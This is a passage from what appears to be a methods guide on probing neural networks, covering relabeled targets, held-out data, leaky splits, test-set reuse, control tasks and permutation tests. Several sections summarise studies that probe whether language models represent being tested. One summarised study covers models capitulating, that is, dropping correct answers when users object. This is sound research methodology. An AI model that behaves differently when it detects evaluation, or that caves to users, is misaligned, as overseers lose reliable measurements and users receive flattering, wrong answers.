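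Searching for a better target makes this outcome more likely. If the researcher tries ten properties and one of them follows sentence length, that one will tend to score highest, because length is easy to read from the activations. Collecting more data only makes this result more consistent. The gain is harder to dispute than a chance gain because the probe did find something in the network. The score is accurate, but the researcher would be wrong to say that the probe detects reasons.

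### Measured effects of flexible choices

Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no real effect, with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level. With four choices combined, the false-positive rate was 60.7%. The table shows how the rate rises as choices are combined.

| What the researcher may choose | False-positive rate |
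|---|---|
| Either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| Whether to control for gender or its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| The outcome measure and the added observations | 14.4% |
| Those two and the gender controls | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

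Choosing between outcome measures is most like choosing between targets, and dropping a condition resembles dropping hard cases. Each of these roughly doubles the false-positive rate on its own, and combining choices raises it much more. Even under a stricter significance threshold of 1%, all four choices together gave false positives in 21.5% of samples. These are rates of false findings, so we can't tell from them how many points a probe's score would rise.

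Simmons and colleagues also made such choices in an experiment with real people. They reported that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). The p-value was 0.33 before they adjusted for the age of each student's father, one of many variables they had collected.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much probe scores rise when the layer, rather than the label, is chosen using the test data. They probed networks trained on recordings of brain activity. For each network and task, they compared the test score of the layer that did best on separate validation data with the best test score of any layer. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 9 of 36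 cases, it changed whether an inner layer appeared to beat the output layer.

Luck explains only part of that 0.034, which also includes cases where the validation data led to a poor choice of layer. The difference can never be negative, by construction. Some of the test sets also cover very few people. The one for Alzheimer's disease has 159 recordings from only four.

Outside probing, 29 teams analysed the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) examined 204 further analyses of these data, all run by AI systems, to see which choices affected the conclusion. One labelling choice, how to handle players in the middle skin-tone category, accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in conclusions. All the choices in their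 model together accounted for 49%, or 29% when they tested the model on analyses not used to fit it.

A wide spread of results can overstate how uncertain the answer is. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman cite a reanalysis of the football study in which the spread shrank greatly once the reanalysis included only analyses that plausibly addressed the same question. They treat choosing exactly which quantity to estimate as another researcher degree of freedom.

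### Thirty-six wordings of one concept

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements for probes. The study varies how researchers turn a concept into examples, which shows how far a score can move when the definition changes. It doesn't observe anyone relabeling a target after a poor fit, so it doesn't show how far scores move in practice.

The probe targets evaluation awareness, meaning whether a language model represents that it is being tested. Researchers average the model's activations over prompts that announce an evaluation and over prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. The resulting direction supplies the weights of a linear probe without training. The probe's score is how far its AUROC on 400 held-out items is from 0.5, at the layer where that distance is largest. Earlier studies used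 such scores to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text inside the prompts and the 400 test items stayed the same. The table shows three pairs on four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All three use the same announcement of a monitored trial and differ only in the description of ordinary use. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

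| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service that answers an app's users | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could therefore report that awareness rises with size, falls with size or has no relation to it, depending on one paragraph of prompt text. Over all 36 pairs, the correlations ran from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two published studies reported correlations of opposite sign, both within this range. They covered largely different models, so the wording may not be the only reason they disagree.

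Four models are very few for a correlation, and in the last row the whole decline comes from the smallest one. Noël checked whether the slopes were noise by recomputing them on separate halves of the test items. The two sets agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87 after an adjustment for the smaller samples. This rules out the choice of items as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether a fifth model would follow the same trend. Two other model families, one with six sizes and one with four, also gave both positive and negative correlations.

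Noël then divided the variation in the scores among its sources. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of it. Much more came from how each model responded to each wording. Different wordings therefore ranked the models differently, which is why extra test items hardly help. A single wording gave a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, where researchers usually want 0.80. Unlimited test items would raise that to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.541. These figures again rest on four models. The other two families gave somewhat different figures, up to 0.263 for a single wording.

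A separate analysis added choices that published descriptions leave unstated, such as which layers to search, whether to ignore blank tokens, whether to truncate long prompts and which line endings the prompt file uses. Across 12 versions that all fit the published description, these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation, more than any other source. During the project, changing only the line endings reversed the sign of one main result.

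The study also found a confound much like sentence length. The test items about evaluation are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the items about ordinary use are real requests from users. A simple classifier based only on which words each item contained separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone gave 0.595, and 0.799 on a second dataset, about refusing harmful requests. Noël then used a form of permutation test, building directions with no information about evaluation by randomly reversing the sign of each pair of examples before averaging. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, partly because the best layer was picked and partly because the two groups are easy to separate. Noël concludes that the published scores are weak evidence that models represent being tested, but not that models lack such a representation.

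The caution from Rohrer and colleagues applies here too. Directions built from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical, compared with more than 0.99 for directions built from the same wording on different items. A model may represent a safety trial and a benchmark as different concepts. If so, the spread overstates the uncertainty about either one, but it still correctly measures how much freedom a researcher has when the method doesn't specify the wording.

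Noël also reports a lapse of this sort. An early version of the check on separate halves required the slopes to agree in sign at least 75% of the time, but they agreed only 70% of the time. After seeing that steeper slopes agreed more often, Noël replaced this criterion with one that required 90% agreement among only the steepest quarter of the slopes. The check then passed, though none of the slopes had changed. The final paper drops the new criterion and describes the episode as "a threshold set after seeing the statistic".

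## Keeping data back for the revised target

A researcher who worries that a revised target scores better only by chance can test it on examples that played no part in choosing it. She has to set these examples aside at the start, because seeing the probe's mistakes on them could influence her choice of target.

### Three sets instead of two

Suppose the researcher with the restaurant reviews starts again with 4,000 of them. Before fitting any probe, she splits them at random into a training set of 2,000, an exploration set of 1,000 and a confirmation set of 1,000. She fits probes on the training set and scores them on the exploration set. If the first target fits badly, she can use the exploration set however she likes, whether to read the mistakes, drop the three-star reviews, try ten recodings or compare layers. The resulting scores are optimistic, so she uses them only to choose among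 the versions she tried.

Once she has chosen a target, she fixes everything that could affect its score: the coding rule, the type of probe and its training settings, the layer, and the result that will count as success. Then she opens the confirmation set, computes the score and reports it, whatever it is. If the new target needs human judgement, such as whether a reviewer gives a reason, the people labelling the confirmation set shouldn't see the probe's predictions. She can score the original target at the same time, so that both scores come from the same fresh reviews.

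These correspond to the training, validation and test sets used in machine learning. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard rule that researchers may go back and forth between the training and validation sets but must use the test set "once and only once". A study with only a training set and a test set leaves researchers no data they can safely use for relabelling.

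Revising the target can inflate the test score even if the probe never trains on the test labels, so the problem is easy to miss. Suppose a researcher has only a training set and a test set, notices that three-star reviews account for many of the test mistakes, and drops those reviews. Her new target depends on the test set. Some of the mistakes were chance errors that wouldn't recur in other reviews, but the new target removes them from the score too. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out that if an analyst uses one validation result to choose what to validate next, the new choice is no longer independent of the held-out data. They add that cross-validation, which rotates the examples through training and testing, doesn't solve this, because the analyst still uses the same examples to choose the analysis and to test it.

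### Splitting related examples

A random split by row is safe only if the rows are unrelated, and in probing data they often aren't. All rows from one source have to go into the same set.

| Data | Keep together | What leaks otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Board positions | The whole game | Near-copies, one move apart |
| Sentences built from templates | All sentences from a template | Wording the probe can memorise |
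| Passages of text | The document | Its topic, author and style |
| Several answers to one question | The question | Its subject and difficulty |
| Matched examples with opposite labels | The pair | A near-copy with the opposite label |

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects two leaks in an earlier version of the paper. The probes use a language model's activations to predict which of two replies a person preferred. One probe used the difference between the activations for the two replies. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference and its exact negative, and a random split by row often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A linear probe with no constant term that gets one of these rows right must also get the other right. The probe scored 84.5% with this split, and 61.5% after Kirin split a larger sample by pair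 and fixed a fault in how the text was shortened.

Kirin's other probe labelled each reply separately. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in its pair was in the training set, with the same conversation but the opposite label. The probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label, so it scored 21.75%, far below the 50% expected by chance. The earlier version treated this low score as key evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. When the data are split by pair, the probe scores 54.9%.

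A leaky split can produce the poor fit that leads a researcher to relabel. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a probe at one layer scored 0.244 when a random split separated matched examples and 0.56 when the split kept them together. Scores from the random split were also useless for choosing a layer.

The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, splitting the data by reasoning trace meant that 97.6% of the validation traces shared a problem with the training data. In its 4-billion-parameter model, the study measured one difference as 0.085 under that split but 0.037 when it split by problem. By contrast, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for corrupted reasoning, found that keeping each problem's variants together changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 in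 any of five models. A researcher can't tell in advance how large the effect will be, but running both splits takes little extra work.

It can also be hard to find the right unit to split by. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a study of language-model benchmarks rather than probes, first split a set of maths templates within each difficulty level, so that no template appeared on both sides. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions, and at least 28 of the roughly 35 questions in the smaller set also reached the held-out set, so the study had to redo the split by original question. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) splits robot recordings by whole episode instead of by video frame.

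Kirin recommends counting the units that appear on both sides of the split, a count that must be zero. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) assigns units to sets with a hash, a fixed function that turns a unit's name into a number. This keeps each unit in the same set when somebody adds data. A random shuffle can change without warning when data is added, even with the same random seed, which would move confirmation examples into the training set.

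Related examples also make a score less precise, as in the earlier example of 20 reviews in 20 rewordings. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a companion to Kirin's paper, accounts for this by resampling whole questions rather than single answers when it computes confidence intervals.

### What it costs to reuse a test set

Hoeffding's inequality shows how much each reuse of a test set weakens its guarantee. Take n independent test items and a probe trained without them. The probability that its test accuracy differs from its true accuracy by τ or more is at most

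2·exp(−2nτ²).

Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives τ = √(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.043, so with 95% confidence the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the probe's true accuracy. The inequality holds for any accuracy and is somewhat conservative; the usual normal approximation gives 3.1 points for a probe that scores around 50%.

If the researcher tests N targets, any one of the N scores could be far off. The chance that at least one is off by τ or more is at most N times the bound above, which gives

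τ = √(ln(2N / 0.05) / 2n).

For 20 targets fixed in advance, N = 20 and the margin is 5.8 points. For two targets, such as the original and one revision, it is 4.7 points.

Now suppose she chooses her 20 targets in turn. After each test, a colleague who holds the test set tells her only whether the target passed some threshold, and she uses the answer to pick the next target. Her first target is fixed. Her second depends on whether the first passed, so there are two candidates for it. There are four candidates for the third, eight for the fourth and 2¹⁹ for the twentieth. The total is

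1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575,

just under the 2²⁰ possible sequences of 20 answers. She will test only 20 of these targets, but which 20 depends on the test data. The margin has to cover every target she might have reached, so N is about 2²⁰ and the margin is 9.4 points. These unused candidates are Gelman and Loken's forking paths, and here it is possible to count them. The argument comes from a longer companion paper, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), which shows that k bits of earlier answers can multiply the probability of an error by at most 2ᵏ.

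The same formula covers researchers who learn more than pass or fail.

| Use of 1,000 test items | Targets she could have reached | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| One target, fixed in advance | 1 | 4.3 |
| 20 targets, fixed in advance | 20 | 5.8 |
| 20 targets, each chosen after pass or fail answers | about 10⁶ | 9.4 |
| 20 targets, each chosen after seeing exact scores | about 10⁵⁷ | 26.0 |
| Two targets, the second chosen after seeing which items were wrong | about 10³⁰¹ | 59.0 |

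An exact score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so each score allows far more paths than a pass or fail. A list of the mistakes can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values. The last row is the ordinary case of relabeling after reading the errors on a test set, and its margin of 59 points is too wide to guarantee anything useful. These figures are for the worst case. A real researcher considers a few dozen targets at most, and her score will usually be inflated by much less, though she can't prove that from the test set she has used.

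The calculation also suggests a simple precaution, which is to tell the researcher only whether each target passed or failed. If she relabels only after failures and stops at the first pass, she can reach her fifth target only by failing four times. Her training and exploration data therefore already determine the whole sequence. She could have written down all 20 targets in advance, so the margin is 5.8 points rather than 9.4. Dividing the 1,000 items into 20 fresh sets of 50 would give a much larger margin of about 26 points.

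### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst query the held-out data many more times. She can examine the training data freely but reaches the held-out data only through the algorithm. Before she starts, she sets a threshold (say four points), an amount of random noise, and a limit on the number of disagreements between training and held-out results.

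1. She submits a target and a probe trained to predict it.
2. The algorithm computes the probe's accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data, and adds noise to the threshold.
3. If the two accuracies differ by less than the noisy threshold, it returns the training accuracy. She learns only that her figure was about right.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with noise added, and takes one from the budget.
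5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The method relies on differential privacy, which guarantees that changing any single example would hardly alter the probability of any answer. The analyst can therefore learn how well a target does overall, but not enough about particular examples to tailor a target to their quirks.

Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label unrelated to any of them. An analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on the reused held-out set, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When the analyst accessed the held-out set through Thresholdout instead, the overfitting disappeared. In another run, where 20 attributes were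 weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

With thousands of activations, a probe's training accuracy is often close to 100%, so almost every question would use up some of the budget. The proof still holds if any other estimate replaces the training accuracy, and the score on an exploration set is the obvious choice.

Even so, most probing datasets are too small for Thresholdout. If the researcher wants answers within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence, for 20 targets and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 4.5 million held-out examples. Counting paths, as above, gives the same margin for 20 pass-or-fail answers with about 3,500 examples. By these bounds, Thresholdout needs fewer examples only when she has tens of thousands of questions. The theorem is very conservative, and Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in the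 experiment than their proof requires. But looser settings don't make small datasets adequate. With 400 exploration and 400 held-out items, two accuracies near 50% will differ by more than four points about one time in four through sampling error alone, and each such difference uses up some of the budget. With 10,000 of each, this practically never happens.

An untouched confirmation set is therefore better for a typical probing study. If the researcher expects to need several attempts, a colleague or a script can hold the set and report only whether each attempt passes or fails.

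### When no unopened data remain

Many researchers will read this advice after they have looked at all their data. A public dataset they haven't used may also be a less independent test than it seems, because errors that other people have reported on it could have suggested the new target.

The best remedy is to collect or generate new examples. For Othello this is easy, because a program can play as many new random games as needed. For reviews, the researcher might collect a later month's worth from the same site. Examples written by a language model are quicker to get but may differ in style from the originals. She can check for this by scoring the original target on the new examples too. If that score has also changed a lot, the new set isn't comparable with the old one.

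She could instead test the frozen target on another network, or on a copy of the same network trained from a different random seed, training a new probe for each. This shows whether the finding depends on one set of weights, but it protects less against a chance gain if she reuses the same examples. Suppose her recoding worked because the reviews the probe got wrong happened to mention a price. A probe on another network trained on similar text will probably get many of the same reviews wrong, and the recoding will seem to work there too. Using new networks and new examples together makes a much stronger test.

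If neither is possible, she can report the result as exploratory, list the earlier targets and their scores, and describe the test that would confirm it.

### Testing on a different kind of data

Testing on new data of the same kind removes gains due to chance but not gains due to a confound, like those of the earlier probe that detected only sentence length. To detect a confound, the researcher also needs a test set in which the confounding property is no longer correlated with the label. For example, most photographs of horses show them on pastures, so a "horse" probe may be detecting grass. When *Probing the Probes* (2025) replaced the backgrounds at random, accuracy fell significantly for every probing method tested.

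Grouped splitting doesn't help with this either. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines methods for predicting whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will fail. A predictor that knew only how often each task fails, and nothing about the current attempt, reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 across all tasks. Between attempts at the same task it scored exactly 0.5, because it gave them all the same prediction. Keeping each task on one side of the split wouldn't reveal that a predictor relies on task difficulty, because difficulty is predictable for new tasks too. The paper cites an earlier predictor that reached 0.841 on held-out tasks using only the tasks' properties. Between attempts at the same task, early predictions were weak for every kind of method tested, including probes on activations.

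Testing a probe on reformatted prompts changed the conclusion in research on evaluation awareness, which Noël probed with 36 pairs of wordings. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests and took high accuracy as evidence that models represent being tested. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on one 8-billion-parameter model, using 1,076 prompts of each kind matched for length. It classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the user requests. Devbunova then had another language model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. The probe had learned to detect the layout,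 and Devbunova concludes that the standard method can't separate sensitivity to layout from awareness of being tested.

Some of those "errors" may match what the model represents, since anyone given a multiple-choice question might reasonably suspect a test, whoever first asked it. But this doesn't restore the original claim, because the probe's output would be the same whether the model represents a test or only a layout.

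Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of layout and purpose. It classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as evaluation, which Devbunova takes as a sign that the probe had learned the underlying concept. This evidence is weaker because the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, and the conversational "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a separate dialogue dataset. The probe may have learned to recognise the sources instead, which could be tested with prompts from a fifth source. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does more to guard against this problem. It builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and evaluates it on four separate datasets.

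A lower score on shifted data doesn't prove that the property is missing. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether a model's answer is correct often failed on new kinds of task. Probes trained and tested within each kind still did well, so the information was there in a different form. The shifted inputs may also carry less information about the target. In one of Garg's experiments, the share of variance a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 under a shift, and the raw scores couldn't show whether the network's representation had become worse or the new data were less informative. To narrow down the cause, the researcher can train a fresh probe on part of the shifted data and test it on the rest.

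She should choose the shifted set before opening the confirmation set, and keep the shifted set closed as well. If she reads the probe's mistakes on the shifted set and relabels again, it becomes exploration data, and she needs another shifted set.

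## Control tasks and selectivity for a revised target

A probe can score well on a revised target, even on fresh data, because it has memorised something that recurs there. In English, "the" is nearly always a determiner and "of" a preposition. A probe that can recognise individual words can learn such tags one word at a time, even if the network does nothing with parts of speech. New sentences mostly reuse the same words, so a confirmation set would not reveal the memorisation.

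### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising alone. They probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English sentences with 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appears, regardless of the surrounding words.

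No network can have learned these tags in advance. The probe has to identify each word from the activations and memorise its tag, and it can only guess the tags of words that its training data lacked. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

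| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its advantage on the real tags may come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 12.2 points on the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. It slightly lowered the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

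Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on memorised tags. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, cautions that this result only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

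### Why a new target needs a new control

A control task is specific to one target. If relabelling changes the number of classes, their frequencies or the unit being labelled, the old control no longer measures how much the probe could gain by memorising the new labels.

Suppose a probe memorises the random labels of a share m of the test words and gives the commonest label for the rest. If that label has frequency q, then

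control accuracy = m + (1 − m)·q.

Control accuracy can rise even if the probe memorises no more than before. Suppose a researcher probes single words in restaurant reviews. Her first target is which of ten topics, such as food, price or service, each word refers to. The topic depends on context, because "cold" may describe the soup or the waiter. After a disappointing score, she asks only whether a word refers to food, merging the other nine topics. In both control tasks, the probe memorises 30% of the test words.

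| | Ten topics | Food or not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest class | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the real target | 74% | 88% |
| Accuracy on the control task | 51% | 79% |
| Selectivity | 23 points | 9 points |

Accuracy rises by 14 points and selectivity falls by 14. If she had kept the old control, she would have reported a selectivity of 37. Part of the rise in accuracy is automatic, because mistaking price for service no longer counts as an error.

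The probe gained 23 of the 49 points available above the control (47%) with ten topics and 9 of 21 (43%) with two classes. On this evidence, the relabeling made little difference, and the fall in selectivity doesn't show that the network represents food less well than it represents topics.

The number of classes matters in published work too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) builds controls for three symbolic tasks by swapping whole label sequences between inputs. The control accuracies stay close to 50%, 24% and 18%, so a probe accuracy of 50% would be at chance level on the first task but well above it on the third.

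Hewitt and Liang's second target, the word that each word depends on grammatically, needed a different control because its labels are positions in a sentence, and their number varies with the sentence's length. Instead of a tag, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. A bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear one, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. These figures are not directly comparable with those for parts of speech, because three rules are easier to learn than 45 tags.

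Labels may also apply to something other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures there. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

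When a probe's target is a restaurant review's verdict, the probe may memorise restaurants, because good restaurants get good reviews. If the new target is whether the reviewer gives a reason, the probe may memorise reviewers instead, since some people always explain themselves. A control that gives each reviewer a random label makes sense only if the same reviewers appear in the training and test data. If the researcher has split the data by reviewer, memorising reviewers can't help the probe on the test data, and the control score will be close to chance.

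If a relabeling doesn't change the unit, the classes or their frequencies, control accuracy shouldn't change either, and selectivity should rise by the same amount as accuracy. The Othello recoding comes close to this case, so a control task would have helped readers interpret each of its two scores but added little information about the gain between them.

### A meaningless recoding for comparison

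A control for the relabeling itself would measure how much a probe improves under an arbitrary recoding of the same form. This control is modeled on placebos in medicine and is not an established practice in probing.

In Othello, a placebo could swap the two colours on a random half of the odd-numbered moves and a random half of the even-numbered ones, instead of on every white turn. This changes about as many labels but is unrelated to whose turn it is. If the network stores colours relative to the player, a linear probe should stay at about 75% accuracy on the placebo labels. Accuracy near 99% would mean that linear probes can fit almost any recoding of the board.

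A placebo should use a fact that is as common, and as easy to read from the activations, as the one used in the recoding. Suppose the researcher recodes the verdict by whether a review mentions a price. A fair placebo might use whether the review mentions a day of the week. One based on a coin toss for each review would be too easy to beat, because the activations contain no information about the coin toss. Suppose her recoding raises the retrained probe's accuracy from 50% to 62%, while ten fair placebos average 59% and range from 55% to 63%. Then nine of the 12 points gained can be explained without any special connection between verdict and price, and the other three aren't enough to put her result outside the placebos' range.

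Placebos matter most when the original classes are unbalanced. Suppose 80% of reviews are positive, half mention a price, and the two facts are unrelated. Always answering "positive" scores 80% on the verdict. The recoded label, verdict XOR price, splits the reviews evenly, so a constant answer scores 50%. But a probe that detects only price can still score 80%, because a positive review has the recoded label "true" exactly when it doesn't mention a price. The probe's margin over a constant answer has grown from zero to 30 points, even though it has no information about the verdict. A well-matched placebo would show the same 30-point margin.

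### Permuting the labels and repeating the search

If the researcher tried several recodings and kept the best, she can also estimate how good the best would look by luck. She applies a standard permutation test to the whole search:

1. She writes down every recoding she allows herself.
2. She trains and scores a probe for each one and records the best score.
3. She shuffles the original labels among the reviews, repeats the entire search and records the best score again.
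4. She does this 999 times. If b of the shuffled searches do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000.

In the earlier example, where the best of ten recodings scored 55% on 400 reviews, about 37% of the shuffled searches would do at least as well. To pass at the 5% level, the best score would have to reach about 57.0%, instead of 54.9% for a single recoding. She doesn't need to estimate how much the recodings overlap, because every shuffled search has the same overlap. In the example where 80% of reviews are positive, the shuffled labels would also score about 80% after recoding, so the false gain would appear in the shuffled searches too.

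Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, apply the same idea to a search over places in the network. They looked for signs that a language model is about to capitulate, or give up a correct answer when a user objects. They scored every attention head, up to 1,920 in one model, then shuffled the outcomes within each question 200 times and recorded the best head's score each time. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the best real head had an AUROC of 0.840, above the shuffled searches' 95th percentile of 0.821. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the best head reached 0.677, just below that model's threshold of 0.678.

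They also compared each head's real score with the mean of its shuffled scores plus two standard deviations. For the best head in the 7-billion-parameter model, that threshold was 0.924, higher than the threshold for the whole search. The shuffled scores had heavy tails, so the standard deviation summarised them badly. Ranking the real score among the shuffled ones, as in step 4, avoids this problem.

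The list in step 1 is essential because a person can't rediscover a recoding from scratch on each shuffled dataset. For the Othello recoding, a valid permutation test would need Nanda to repeat his 20 hours of work on hundreds of shuffled datasets without knowing which was real. If a researcher reads the errors, thinks of a recoding and then adds it to a list, the list omits the recodings she would have thought of if the errors had been different. The searches on shuffled data then cover too few recodings, which makes the p-value too small. A search by a program is easier to test. Even a language model that proposes recodings from the errors could repeat its search on shuffled data, provided the prompt and settings stay fixed.

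A permutation test still checks only whether a result could be due to chance. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 57.1% of the heads in the first layer exceeded their own permutation thresholds. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that heads this early cannot encode whether the model will capitulate. The episodes they compared used different kinds of objection, so the heads were probably detecting, in part, differences in wording.

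### Baselines for confounds

A probe can have high selectivity while relying on something that only correlates with the target, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target. The earlier sentence-length probe scored 90% on whether a reviewer gives a reason. If the researcher gave each review a random label, the probe could do no better than 50% on new reviews, so its selectivity would be high, at 40 points. A control for memorisation doesn't detect the probe's reliance on sentence length, because the link between length and giving a reason carries over to new reviews.

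A classifier that sees only the word count does detect it, because it also scores 90%. Garg builds a general method on this comparison. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The probe's result is its share of the distance between them:

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The share is zero for the sentence-length probe. Garg also used only short fragments of the text to compute floors for several published probes of the Llama-2 language models. Scores for the place probes, on the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, are shares of variance explained. Scores for the user probes, on one 13-billion-parameter model, are accuracies. Garg sets the ceilings to 1 because they are unknown.

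| Target | Floor from text alone | Published probe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| Location of US places | 0.46 | 0.80 and 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | −17% and 4% |
| Age of the user | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| Education of the user | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |

The spelling of a name therefore explains much of the worldwide score, but a substantial part remains unexplained. For New York, spelling explains the whole score, plausibly because the names include boroughs and numbers. The shares for users mean little because only two or three points separate the floor from the ceiling. Language models wrote those conversations to reveal each user's attributes, so the wording indicates the attributes whether or not Llama-2 represents them.

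The method also explains why a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 in Garg's experiment with shifted data. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling before the shift and 82% after it, so the new data contained less information and the representation was no worse.

The choice of baseline is another researcher degree of freedom. A linear black-and-white probe for Othello recovers 33% of the distance above a baseline that uses only the square and move number. Against a baseline that also uses who placed each disc, the figure is −30%, meaning the probe does worse than the baseline. Garg recommends fixing the baseline before looking at probe scores and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting a series of baselines that each use more information than the last.

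A network with random weights provides another baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) probed an untrained BERT, a language model, for the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and the probe still beat chance. They propose testing every result against randomised networks, and report that this removes some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller. For a relabeling, the researcher should score both the old and new targets on the random network. If the new target raises that score as much as it raises the trained network's, training explains none of the gain. This comparison can't be made for the Othello paper because its random-network figures are doubtful.

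Comparing a probe's accuracy on trained and untrained networks can hide what the trained network learned, because random networks often preserve word identity very well. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on an untrained network (97.1%) as on ELMo's second layer (97.0%), but its selectivity was only 1.6 on the untrained network, compared with 8.8 on ELMo.

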